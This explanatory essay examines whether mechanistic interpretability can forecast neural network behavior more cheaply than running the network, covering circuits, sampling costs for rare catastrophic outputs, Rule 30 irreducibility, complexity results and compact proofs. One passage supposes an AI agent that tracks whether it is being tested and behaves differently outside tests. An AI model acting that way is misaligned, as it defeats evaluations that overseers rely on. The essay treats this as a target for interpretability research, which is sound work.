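# Whether mechanistic interpretability can predict neural network behavior more cheaply than running the network

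## What counts as predicting a network without running it

Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the algorithm inside a trained neural network by studying its internal parts. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluating, predicting and controlling behavior as the field's aims. But anyone who has a copy of a network can already predict what it will do by running it. Interpretability adds something as a method of prediction only if it needs less computation than that, or if it answers questions that no practical number of runs would settle. Whether it can do either depends a good deal on what is being predicted and on how much computation the alternative would have taken.

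### Weights, activations and the forward pass

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards. The calculation also produces intermediate numbers, called activations, which differ from one input to the next. The calculation proceeds in layers. Each layer multiplies the activations it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and puts the sums through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

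Most current language models are transformers, a design that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to these numbers in two steps. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a multilayer perceptron transforms each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. To write an answer, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes through the model.

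In a dense network, one that uses all its weights on every token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. That gives the usual rule of two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per weight per token, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) calls the standard accounting. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives a fuller formula:

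forward pass ≈ 2N + 2 × layers × context length × width

Here N is the number of weights, excluding the tables that turn tokens into numbers, and width is how many numbers represent each token. The extra term is the computation for attention over earlier text. Its ratio to the main term, 2N, is about context length ÷ (12 × width). For a width of 4,096, that is roughly 8 percent at 4,096 tokens of context and more than 250 percent at 128,000. For short contexts, 2N is close enough, so GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, needs about 350 billion FLOPs per token.

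Forecasting the next token by inspecting a network's weights takes as much computation as a forward pass if the inspection does even one or two operations on each weight. It also takes about as much time. Patel and Singh (2026) explain in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that a chip generating text one token at a time has to fetch the weights from memory for every token and uses each fetched weight only once, while its arithmetic units sit mostly idle. Fetching is the slow part, so just reading the weights takes about as long as the pass. A forecast that takes less work than a single pass therefore can't read all the weights. It has to use something prepared in advance, either a summary or at least a record of which small part of the network matters.

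This argument has two qualifications. First, some models divide their weights among "experts" and use only a few experts for each token. Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion weights but uses 12.9 billion at a time, so a method that reads all of them reads more than three times as many as one pass does. The second qualification favors the forecaster. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes reasoning models, which generate a long sequence of "thoughts" before the answer. If that sequence runs to 10,000 tokens, reading the weights once takes a ten-thousandth of the work of producing the full response. So a method that reads every weight can't take less work than one pass, but it might still take much less than generating a full answer.

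### Features and circuits

Interpretability researchers build their summaries from features and circuits. A feature is a direction or unit in a network's activations that represents something identifiable. Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, researchers look for directions that combine many neurons. Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or weakening a feature change the behavior associated with it. A circuit is a set of features or components, with the connections among them, that carries out an identifiable part of the computation.

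Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) give a small example in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, which leaves few enough connections to trace by hand. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In an early layer, one neuron becomes active on either kind of opening quote, and a second neuron is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the network predicts. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The network still does the task almost perfectly when every other node is frozen at its average value, but does badly without these 12.

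Someone who knows this circuit can predict the closing quote by checking the opening one. This replaces a forward pass with a single comparison, which is about the best that low-compute prediction can do. It is also very narrow, because the circuit covers only a choice between two tokens, on inputs already known to be of the right kind.

### What a forecast can be about

People who say that a network is or isn't predictable often have different forecasts in mind, and each forecast has its own competitor.

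| Forecast | Rival method | What the rival costs |
|---|---|---|
| The exact output on one input | Running the network | One forward pass per token |
| The average output over a distribution of inputs | Sampling | k passes, for a squared error of variance ÷ k |
| The probability p of a rare output | Sampling | Many more than 1/p passes |
| That no input of some kind gives a certain output | Exhaustive checking | One pass for every possible input |
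| Behavior on unfamiliar inputs | Running the network on examples, if anyone has them | One pass per example |
| A coarse fact, such as "it will win" | A small imitation model, or the past record | A fraction of a pass |

Sampling means running the network on k random inputs and averaging the outputs. The expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by k, so the typical error is proportional to 1/√k, and each additional correct decimal digit requires a hundred times as many passes. Sampling is a strong baseline because it requires no understanding of the network.

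Sampling works much less well for rare outputs. If an event has a small probability p, estimating p from k sampled inputs gives an expected squared error of about p/k. Always guessing zero gives a squared error of p², so sampling is better only when k exceeds 1/p. Estimating p to within about ten percent takes roughly 100/p passes, or a hundred million for a one-in-a-million event. If the event never occurs in k passes, a tester can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that p is below about 3/k.

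Knowledge of a network's structure helps most in this case. *Competing with sampling*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, gives an example. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each holds on one input in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling for it directly would take around 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately takes around 3 million. These figures are orders of magnitude, enough to expect about one occurrence of each event. The reduction comes entirely from knowing that the conditions are independent, which sampling could not have established in anywhere near so few runs. ARC calls an estimate mechanistic when it follows deductively from the network's structure, without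 assuming that unseen inputs resemble seen ones. The example is deliberately simple, and ARC expects the structure in real networks to be far more complicated.

Running the network on every possible input is the only alternative to a proof that gives certainty, but it becomes impossible even for short prompts. The models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ possible prompts of three tokens and about 10⁴⁷ of ten. Even a very laborious proof can therefore take less computation than checking every prompt.

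Forecasts about unfamiliar inputs are an odder case, because they may not be meant to save computation. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. On the training data, checking that a string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses worked as well as checking that they nested properly. All the models classified familiar strings nearly perfectly, but they differed on strings where the two rules disagree, such as a closing parenthesis followed by an opening one. Some models had attention heads that, on familiar strings, tracked the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. Models with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings.

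This saves no computation, because Li and colleagues had to run the models to see the attention patterns and could just as easily have run them on a thousand unfamiliar strings. The result matters when nobody has the unfamiliar inputs yet. It also poses a problem for anyone who equates prediction with understanding the mechanism. When the researchers flattened the attention patterns, models with one type of these heads became better at following the nesting rule, so those heads had predicted that the models would follow the rule even though they worked against it.

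Coarse facts are often easy to predict when exact ones are not. A beginner playing a strong chess program can predict the result but not a single move. But coarse facts can also be predicted with little compute in other ways, such as from the program's past results or with a small network trained to copy the large one's outputs. An imitator with one percent of the weights uses about one percent of the compute per pass and explains nothing. An explanation that predicts well with one percent of the compute should therefore be compared with that imitator, since comparing it only with the full network overstates its advantage. Replacement models, which swap parts of a network for more interpretable imitations, should be compared with small imitators too.

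### Counting the cost

A fair comparison includes the compute needed to find the explanation (F), to make each forecast with it (c), and to make each forecast with the rival method (R), as well as the accuracy of both methods. Over n forecasts, the explanation uses an average of F/n + c compute per forecast. If both methods are equally accurate, the explanation starts to save compute after F/(R − c) forecasts.

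If a dense network has 10 billion weights, a pass takes 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs, so an explanation that took 10¹⁸ FLOPs to find used as much compute as 50 million passes. If the explanation forecasts single tokens at 10⁹ FLOPs each, it saves 1.9 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per forecast and makes up for the compute used to find it after about 53 million forecasts. If it can also answer questions about averages with the compute of a thousand passes, where sampling would take a million, it makes up for that compute after about 50 questions. A single question is enough if it concerns a rare output that would take a hundred million passes to measure.

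Finding an explanation can take much more compute than this. ARC would allow the search to use as much compute as training the network did. Training takes about 6N FLOPs per token, and a forecast can save at most the 2N FLOPs of the single pass it replaces, so the search needs at least three forecasts per training token to break even. According to Patel and Singh, Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so breaking even would take at least 45 trillion forecasts. ARC wants to estimate the probability of catastrophe, which would otherwise take an infeasible amount of sampling, and it considers doubling the training compute a small sacrifice for that.

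FLOP counts also leave out people's time. Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, and they had picked those circuits because they looked simple. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that its method took a few hours of human effort per prompt, on prompts of only tens of words, and captured only a fraction of the computation. Automation has probably reduced this effort since, but behavioral testing needed much less to begin with. As Barez and colleagues point out, it takes only forward passes and a comparison of the outputs with reference answers. Making the network easier to interpret can also take more compute. Gao and colleagues' sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of comparable ability.

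An "explanation" could defeat this kind of bookkeeping by containing the answer, worked out beforehand with any amount of computation, so that each forecast is perfectly accurate and needs almost no further computation. ARC blocks this by fixing the explanation before choosing a context at random, and by limiting the explanation to roughly the size of the network, which is too small to hold a table of answers for every context. The precaution seems sensible for interpretability claims in general, since an explanation that works only for the question its makers started with saves no work.

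### Short descriptions and fast ones

A compact description of a network does not necessarily make its behavior predictable with little computation. For example, an instruction to square a number a billion times, keeping only the last hundred digits each time, fits on one line, but following it takes a billion steps unless one knows a shortcut. Similarly, the training code, the random seed and a pointer to the data form a fairly short description of a trained network, but using them to predict an output means repeating the whole training run.

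ARC discusses compression in a similar sense, as a shorter program that quickly rebuilds the original program and then runs it. The shorter program may reveal structure that an estimator can exploit, but it saves no time on a single input. Stephen Wolfram's notion of computational irreducibility also concerns speed. A process is irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with substantially less work than running it, and even a process with a very short rule can be irreducible.

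An explanation can also be large but fast to use. A table with the network's answer to every three-token prompt would be enormous, but looking up an answer would take almost no time. ARC's explanations lie somewhere in between, since they may be as large as the network and just as unreadable to a human. A method that reads all of such an explanation for each forecast uses about as much compute as a forward pass, so it may need less compute than sampling many runs, but not less than a single run. The quotation-mark circuit is both short and fast, but there is no general reason to expect the same of explanations for more complicated behavior.

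### Forecasts and after-the-fact explanations

Much interpretability work starts from an output that the researchers have already seen. Researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found features for Texas active on the way to "Austin", and when they swapped in the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This intervention was a real test because it could have failed, but it used a prompt that the model had already processed. Such an explanation requires computation for both the original run and the analysis, so it can save computation only if it also applies to prompts that nobody has run. Li and colleagues observe that interpretability researchers often predict the effects of interventions but rarely predict outputs on unseen inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) likewise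 calls for methods that predict problematic behavior instead of only summarizing past behavior.

One of the sparse models provides an example of a prediction made before the run. The model had to close a Python list with either one bracket or two. Gao and colleagues found that an attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and that a later head makes the model output two brackets when the average is high enough. Stray open brackets in a comment before the list should therefore raise the average and produce a double bracket where one is correct, while a very long nested list should dilute it and produce a single bracket where two are correct. Both errors appeared when the researchers tried such inputs, and the attack also worked on dense models of similar ability. Random samples of ordinary code would seldom contain such a comment, so the circuit was useful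 mainly for showing which inputs to test. It did not provide an error rate, and understanding it took about a day's work.

Some methods fall between forecasting a model's behavior and explaining it afterward. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a system that condenses a model's activations into a short list of concepts and uses the list to answer questions about how the model will behave. Researchers can then check the answers against what the model does. The model must process a text before the system can use its activations, and by then it has done almost all the computation needed to produce the next token. Most of the computation for a reasoning model's answer thousands of tokens later still remains, and an accurate forecast at that point could save it.

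## What complexity theory and computational irreducibility imply

Predicting an answer that a model will reach thousands of tokens later saves computation only if there is a way to get that answer with less computation than running the model. Some computations appear to have no such shortcut. Stephen Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that these computations are common, and critics of interpretability have used his idea to argue that the only way to find out what a large neural network will do is to run it. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, only partly supports this conclusion.

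### Rule 30 and its pockets of order

Wolfram's favorite example is Rule 30, a program that starts with a row of black and white cells and keeps adding rows underneath. Each new cell gets the same color as the cell to its upper left if the cells directly above it and to its upper right are both white. Otherwise, it gets the opposite of the upper-left cell's color.

If the first row of Rule 30 contains a single black cell, the column beneath that cell looks random. Wolfram's *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* reports that 500,025,038 of the column's first billion cells are black and that none of his statistical tests found a significant departure from randomness. The direct way to find the nth cell is to fill in the rows above it, which takes about n² cell updates. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether it can be done in fewer than about n steps. He strongly suspects that it can't,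 but he has no proof. The question was still open in October 2026, according to *Rule 30*, a page from the hobby project Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler.

A very similar program, Rule 150, does have a shortcut. Write black as 1 and white as 0, and call the three cells above p, q and r from left to right. The new cell is the remainder after dividing one of these sums by 2:

Rule 150: p + q + r

Rule 30: p + q + r + qr

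Under Rule 150, the nth cell in the column next to the middle depends only on whether the binary form of n ends in an even or an odd number of zeros. Finding the billionth cell therefore requires checking at most 30 binary digits, while computing every row would take around 10¹⁸ updates. As far as anyone knows, the one extra term in Rule 30 eliminates this shortcut. The nonlinear functions between a neural network's layers have a similar effect. Without them, a hundred linear layers would reduce to a single matrix multiplication. The nonlinear functions prevent that shortcut, but this doesn't show that there are no others.

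Even an irreducible process has predictable aspects. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram argues that every such process has infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility". In Rule 30, the cells on any diagonal that runs alongside the pattern's right edge form a repeating sequence. Its period is always a power of two, as *Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler* explains, so anyone who has computed one full cycle can look up a cell on that diagonal in row one trillion. *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2023) proves that a regular, nested pattern appears in this part of Rule 30 and in a wider family of similar rules. This repetition doesn't help predict the middle column, because each row takes the column onto a deeper diagonal and the periods soon become enormous. The 54th diagonal repeats only after 4,194,304 rows.

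Wolfram also tried to get a neural network to find such pockets. He trained a network with about 800,000 weights on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton (the same general type of program as Rule 30) to predict the bottom half of each pattern from the top half. It usually got the simple regions right and the complicated ones only roughly right.

Averages can be another pocket of reducibility, and this one bears directly on forecasting networks. Suppose that every cell in Rule 30's first row is black or white with equal probability, independently of the others. Each new cell takes the color of its upper-left neighbor or the opposite color, depending only on the other two cells above it. Since the upper-left neighbor is equally likely to be black or white whatever the other two cells are, so is the new cell. A slightly longer version of the argument shows that the new cells are also independent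 of one another, so the same reasoning applies to every later row. The probability that a given cell in the millionth row is black is therefore exactly one half, and we can work this out without computing any rows. Estimating it to within about half a percentage point by sampling would take 10,000 runs of about a trillion cell updates each.

So a process can be irreducible on each input and still have an average that takes almost no computation to find. ARC's matching sampling principle is roughly the conjecture that neural networks also have structure that an estimator can use this way. Rule 30 is an unusually clean case, and the argument gives no information about the column under a single black cell.

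### Irreducibility applied to neural networks

Critics of interpretability argue that large neural networks are more like forests than planets, because training builds up complicated structure that nobody designed. An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without following it through every orbit. An ecologist can't do the same for a forest, because many local interactions keep producing new conditions, but can often explain afterward why the forest changed as it did. The critics conclude that once a large network acts as an agent in a complicated environment, the most efficient way to learn what it will do is to run it in exactly that environment. Coarse models, such as those of game theory, might still give reliable predictions, but only about a narrow range of things. As a warning, the critics cite the Human Brain Project, a European program that tried and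 failed to simulate a whole brain.

The argument from the Human Brain Project's failure rests mostly on a loose analogy between brains and neural networks. Neuroscientists can record only a small part of a brain's activity and can never repeat an experiment exactly, while researchers who have a network's weights can read every activation, change any of them and run the same input again. The project may also have failed because of poor management and inflated goals. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that networks lack shortcuts, though none of this proves that shortcuts exist.

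A more basic objection is that predictability comes in degrees, while a process is either irreducible or not. Chemists and ecologists both use simplified models of systems they could never follow in full detail. Chemists' models often hold up well under new conditions, while ecologists' models often don't, and we can't tell which field interpretability will resemble by calling a network irreducible. It also matters whether a forecast must be certain or only likely to be right. Hardly any science outside fundamental physics can guarantee its predictions in unfamiliar conditions, so a lack of guarantees isn't a special defect of interpretability.

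Coarse forecasts are the clearest case. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. People can predict that it will beat an amateur without knowing what moves it will make, normally because they know its record. But if a researcher inspected an unfamiliar chess network and found that it searches through possible continuations and gives high values to winning positions, they could guess that it plays well without having seen a game. An AI agent might similarly contain a signal that tracks whether it is in a test, and changing that signal might change how the agent behaves. Knowing this would help a researcher forecast the agent's behavior outside tests, though not any particular action. This example is optimistic, but irreducibility doesn't rule it out.

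Critics reasonably reply that a signal may mean something different in new conditions, and that much of an agent's behavior depends on things outside its weights. For example, a complete understanding of an email assistant wouldn't reveal which emails people will send it. But running the assistant in a laboratory has the same limitation, because the testers don't know which emails it will receive either.

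The argument also doesn't apply to most kinds of forecast. If every output of a network were irreducible, no forecast of an exact output could take much less work than one run. But estimating an average or the frequency of a rare event by running the network can take thousands or billions of runs. An average can be easy to calculate even when the individual runs are irreducible, as in Rule 30 with a random first row.

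### Goals as cheap predictors

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a way to predict complicated systems with very little computation, which he called the *intentional stance*. It means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals, and predicting that it will do whatever would serve those goals if the beliefs were true. The system doesn't really need to have a mind for this to work.

The method is useful even when the mechanism is fully known. An engineer with a complete wiring diagram of a thermostat can still predict, just from its "goal" of keeping the room at 20 degrees, that the heating will come on when someone opens a window in winter. The method avoids far more work with a chess program. Tracing the program's calculation may take billions of operations, but a player who assumes it wants to win can see at a glance that it will capture an undefended queen.

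These forecasts fail when the system is incompetent or we have its goal slightly wrong. If the thermostat hangs beside a hot lamp, the room will stay cold, and the wiring diagram and the lamp's position explain why. People usually infer the goal from past behavior, which requires no interpretability. Internal evidence becomes useful when two goals or rules fit everything observed so far. This was true of the parenthesis-checking transformers that Li and colleagues trained, and their attention heads gave some indication of which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar strings. An inspection that takes a lot of work could therefore be worthwhile if it helps choose between two simple predictors, because each forecast would then need hardly any computation.

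### What the time hierarchy theorem proves

Complexity theory shows that some forecasts have no large shortcut. Suppose a forecaster worked for every program. Given a program, its input and a number of steps t, it would always determine correctly, in at most t/2 steps, whether the program will output "yes" within t steps. A programmer could then write a contrary program that runs the forecaster on the contrary program's own code and outputs the opposite of the forecast. If the forecast is "yes", the program outputs "no". Otherwise, it outputs "yes", and it finishes within t steps because the forecast used at most half of them. The forecast is wrong in both cases, so no such forecaster can exist.

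In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used this kind of construction to prove the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. For example, a computer can solve some problems in about n³ steps, for inputs of length n, but not in about n². The theorem doesn't depend on any unproven assumption.

The time hierarchy theorem is much less informative about trained networks. Its proof relies on a contrary program that contains the forecaster and does the opposite of what it predicts, and ordinary training doesn't produce networks like that. The theorem also concerns inputs that can grow without limit. A network with a fixed context length has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle a large enough lookup table could replace it. To show that a particular language model has no practical shortcut, someone would have to prove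 a lower bound on the time needed to compute that model's function, and the theorem doesn't provide one. Wolfram notes that such bounds are hard to prove even for very simple programs. When he announced his prizes, almost all the known explicit bounds were weak, amounting to little more than the time needed to read the input.

Cryptographic obfuscation scrambles a program so that someone reading its code can learn almost nothing beyond what its outputs reveal. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, this is possible, so no interpretability method can work on every possible set of weights. Interpretability researchers therefore have to rely on trained networks being more orderly than the worst case.

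### One pass and many passes

Irreducibility is about long chains of sequential steps, and a single forward pass isn't a long chain. Most of its huge number of operations happen in parallel. A model with 100 layers goes through a few hundred sequential stages whether the question is easy or hard. It can't work through a million rows of Rule 30 one at a time in a single pass, so it can give the right value for a cell in the millionth row only if it has a shortcut, has memorized the value or guesses correctly.

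In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied transformers whose numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. They proved that one pass of such a transformer can be reproduced by circuits of constant depth that may use gates that count how many of their inputs are on. These circuits can add, multiply and sort long lists of numbers. Complexity theorists generally suspect that they can't solve some problems that seem to require many steps in a row, but this was unproven when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote.

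Generating text removes the limit on depth, because each new token can depend on all the earlier ones. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the gain depends on how many intermediate tokens the model may write. If that number grows only logarithmically with input length, the gain is small. If it can grow polynomially, such transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A long written answer can then contain essentially any practical computation, including ones with no shortcut. No method that uses far fewer steps than the model could predict the final answer for every prompt, because some prompts would make the model run a program of the kind that the time hierarchy theorem covers.

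But forecasting such an answer may still take much less computation than running the model. Suppose a model with 10 billion weights works out the first thousand rows of Rule 30 by writing about a million cells, one token each. That takes at least 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. An ordinary program that applies the same rule needs a few million operations, billions of times fewer, because it avoids the large amount of computation the neural network uses for each step. This is true even if Rule 30 itself is perfectly irreducible.

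In this example the prompt already reveals the algorithm. If the model had instead learned an algorithm that nobody had written down, interpretability researchers would first have to recover it, and their forecast would be right only where the model executed it correctly. Still, a network can be a wasteful implementation of an irreducible process, and knowing the process would then save a lot of computation. How much of a large model's computation is wasteful in this way is an empirical question.

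### Explanations shorter than the network

A different result concerns the length of an explanation. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats both the network and its explanation as functions from inputs to outputs. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Rao's "complexity gap" theorem covers a model f and an explanation g:

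if K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x

The constant c doesn't depend on the model. If g matched f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so f would have a program shorter than its own shortest program, which is a contradiction.

This is correct, and it probably means that any account of a large language model short enough for a person to read is wrong somewhere. But the theorem allows for an explanation that fails on only one of the roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, as well as one that fails on half of them. The first would be excellent for estimating averages, but an auditor might still worry about it, because the theorem doesn't identify the failing input or show that it is harmless.

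K measures a program's length, not its running time, so the theorem does not limit speed either. K also cannot be computed in general, so it can be difficult even to show that the theorem applies to a given network and explanation.

Rao also considers functions whose output changes at most L times as fast as their input. One can approximate such a function by dividing the input space into small cubes and storing one output for each. With d input dimensions and an allowed error of δ, the number of cubes grows roughly as (L/δ)ᵈ, which is around 10¹⁰⁰ when L/δ is 10 and d is 100. Rao concludes that explanations of high-dimensional models must be exponentially large. That can't be true of every such function, since a constant function meets the same condition and takes one number to describe. A network's weights also describe it exactly, in far less space than a table of outputs this large.

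Rao also argues that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate in one region of the input space. The quotation-mark circuit from Gao and colleagues fits this description.

### The difficulty of finding circuits

Even where a small circuit exists, finding it may take a great deal of computation. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analyzed this problem for multilayer perceptrons, which are stacks of fully connected layers and one of the two main components of a transformer. One version of the problem starts with a network, one input and a number u. The task is to find a set of at most u neurons that produces the network's output on that input when all other neurons are removed, or to show that no such set exists.

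Trying every set of ten neurons is impractical even in a network with only 1,000 neurons, which has about 2.6 × 10²³ such sets. Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of the problem are NP-hard, so a method that solved every case in polynomial time would also solve many famous problems for which no such method is known. The difficulty remains in shallow networks, and many of the problems are still hard when an approximate answer is enough.

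Some of the difficulty comes from the way neurons interact. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) showed that explaining an output by the smallest set of input features that fixes it is hard for multilayer perceptrons but easy for a single perceptron, which compares one weighted sum with a threshold. For a single perceptron, one can rank the features by how much each could change the sum and take them in that order until the output is fixed. This doesn't work with several layers, because the effect of one feature depends on the others.

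More modest searches are feasible. Adolfi and colleagues define a "quasi-minimal" circuit as one that reproduces the behavior and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it, though its other neurons may be useless. If the full network shows the behavior and the empty one doesn't, then removing neurons one by one, in any order, must break the behavior at some point. A binary search, which repeatedly halves the range that must contain a break, finds such a removal in about 20 checks for a network of a million neurons. The resulting circuit might still contain most of the network, in which case it would save little computation.

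A circuit found in this way also matches the network on only one input. Adolfi and colleagues distinguish such local circuits from global ones, which must match on all inputs, and show that the two kinds are not equally hard to find. They think this helps explain why researchers sometimes find circuits that seem faithful on the examples they tested but fail on others. This is a serious problem for forecasting, because a local circuit describes an output that someone has already computed.

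However, these are worst-case results about finding an explanation, not using one. Predicting a network's behavior with less compute than running it doesn't require the smallest possible circuit, and a trained network may be much easier to search than the specially constructed networks in a hardness proof. Gao and colleagues found small circuits in networks they had trained to have few connections. The hardness results are a good reason to doubt that one automatic method will find the best circuit in every network, but they don't show how much compute the search will take in a typical one.

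### Hardness conjectures that have fallen

Many claims that a problem has no faster algorithm depend on conjectures, and several prominent ones turned out to be false in October 2026. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n integers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and researchers widely believed that no method could lower the exponent. An internal Anthropic model found a method that lowers it to 1.9992, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) simplified and strengthened the model's proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs*. The same method reduces the exponent for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995. For a list of a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent by itself would reduce the work by less than 2 percent, so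 a faster algorithm can refute a conjecture and still save too little computation to be useful for prediction.

The exponential time hypothesis was refuted in the same month. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of simple conditions. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. OpenAI found an algorithm that beats this bound for every c, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another proof, which has been formalized in the proof checker Lean. The result also refutes a stronger version, known as SETH.

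Theorists had used SETH to argue that transformers can't avoid some of their computation. Josh Alman and Zhao Song showed in 2023 that if SETH is true, no algorithm can closely approximate attention in much less than quadratic time in the context length, at least when the input values are large enough. Because SETH is false, that argument no longer establishes anything about attention. Its conclusion might still be true, since a faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not automatically provide one for attention. Fortnow says more generally that the consequences of the two hypotheses might still be true.

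The new 3SUM method comes closer to attention because it computes selected entries in the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one, and attention scores come from the same kind of product. But the method requires the long side to be at least the 18th power of the short side. For an attention head that uses 128 numbers per token, that means a context of about 10³⁸ tokens.

The NP-hardness results on circuits still hold, and Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity that OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for other NP problems such as the traveling salesman problem. But the claim that shallow networks remain hard to search relies on a different assumption, which the exponential time hypothesis would have implied. That assumption may well be true, though one of the main reasons for believing it is gone.

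In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Bill Gasarch published a note he had written two years earlier accepting all three of the now-refuted conjectures. His evidence was mostly that many people had looked for faster algorithms and hadn't found any. He now suggests weaker replacements, such as that no algorithm solves 3SUM with a running-time exponent below 1.5, though he jokes that an AI will eventually find one slightly below that. The case for Rule 30 being irreducible also rests largely on failed searches for shortcuts, and far fewer people have searched for shortcuts through any particular trained network.

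## Proofs about small trained networks

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained hundreds of tiny transformers, worked out the algorithm these had learned, and used it to prove how often each one gives the right answer without testing it on every possible input. The proofs took far less computation than full testing, but shorter proofs gave much weaker guarantees.

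### Proofs that consist mostly of computation

A proof of this kind has two parts. One is a program that reads a network's weights and outputs a number. The other is a mathematical argument that this number is never too high:

program's output ≤ network's accuracy over all inputs

The argument covers every network with the same architecture, so people need to write it only once. Running the program on a particular network then proves that the network's accuracy is at least the program's output. The computation is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the FLOPs needed to run the program.

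A program that always outputs zero gives a valid proof with no computation, but the guarantee is worthless. A brute-force proof, at the other extreme, runs the network on every input and outputs the network's exact accuracy. An explanation of the network is useful here if it allows a proof in between, with a guarantee nearly as good as brute force for much less computation. For example, if the explanation implies that the network handles thousands of inputs in the same way, the program can check them all at once. Proof length therefore measures how much the explanation reduces the computation needed for checking.

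Researchers usually test an explanation by replacing the parts of the network it treats as unimportant with zeros, averages or values from other inputs, and checking whether the network still works. A proof has to hold even for the most damaging values those parts could take, so a wrong explanation lowers the guaranteed accuracy but never makes the guarantee false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade explanations from any source for both accuracy and simplicity.

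### Finding the largest of four numbers

The networks are trained to output the largest of K numbers, a task called Max-of-K. In the main experiments K is 4 and the numbers are integers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. Gross and colleagues could not run the brute-force proof on sequences longer than four. Each network is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no multilayer perceptron, and it represents each token with 32 numbers. They trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences. The networks' average accuracy over all possible sequences was 99.92 percent.

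All 151 networks use roughly the same algorithm. The attention head takes a weighted average of information from the four tokens, and the weight on a number grows about 3.4 times with each increase of one in its value. In a sequence that contains 50 and 47, the 50 gets about 40 times as much weight as the 47. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path, which carries the last token to the output without going through the head. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but the largest of four random numbers is that small only about once in 7,000 sequences.

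The attention scores come from a product of several matrices. Multiplying these out gives a 64 × 64 table, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number that might receive attention. A singular value decomposition splits the table into simple patterns and measures the strength of each. The strongest pattern, which is that larger numbers get higher scores, has a strength of about 7,800, while the next has a strength of only about 13. This one rule therefore describes almost everything in the table.

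### Shortening the proof

The first shortcut relies on attention being a weighted average. Suppose a sequence has a given largest number and a given last number, and its remaining positions contain two different smaller numbers. Gross and colleagues proved that, roughly speaking, the network gets this sequence right if it gets the sequences right that contain only one of the two smaller numbers. The program therefore checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers and assumes the worst-case order, which leaves fewer than 200,000 combinations. The researchers call this the cubic proof because the number of combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3 percent.

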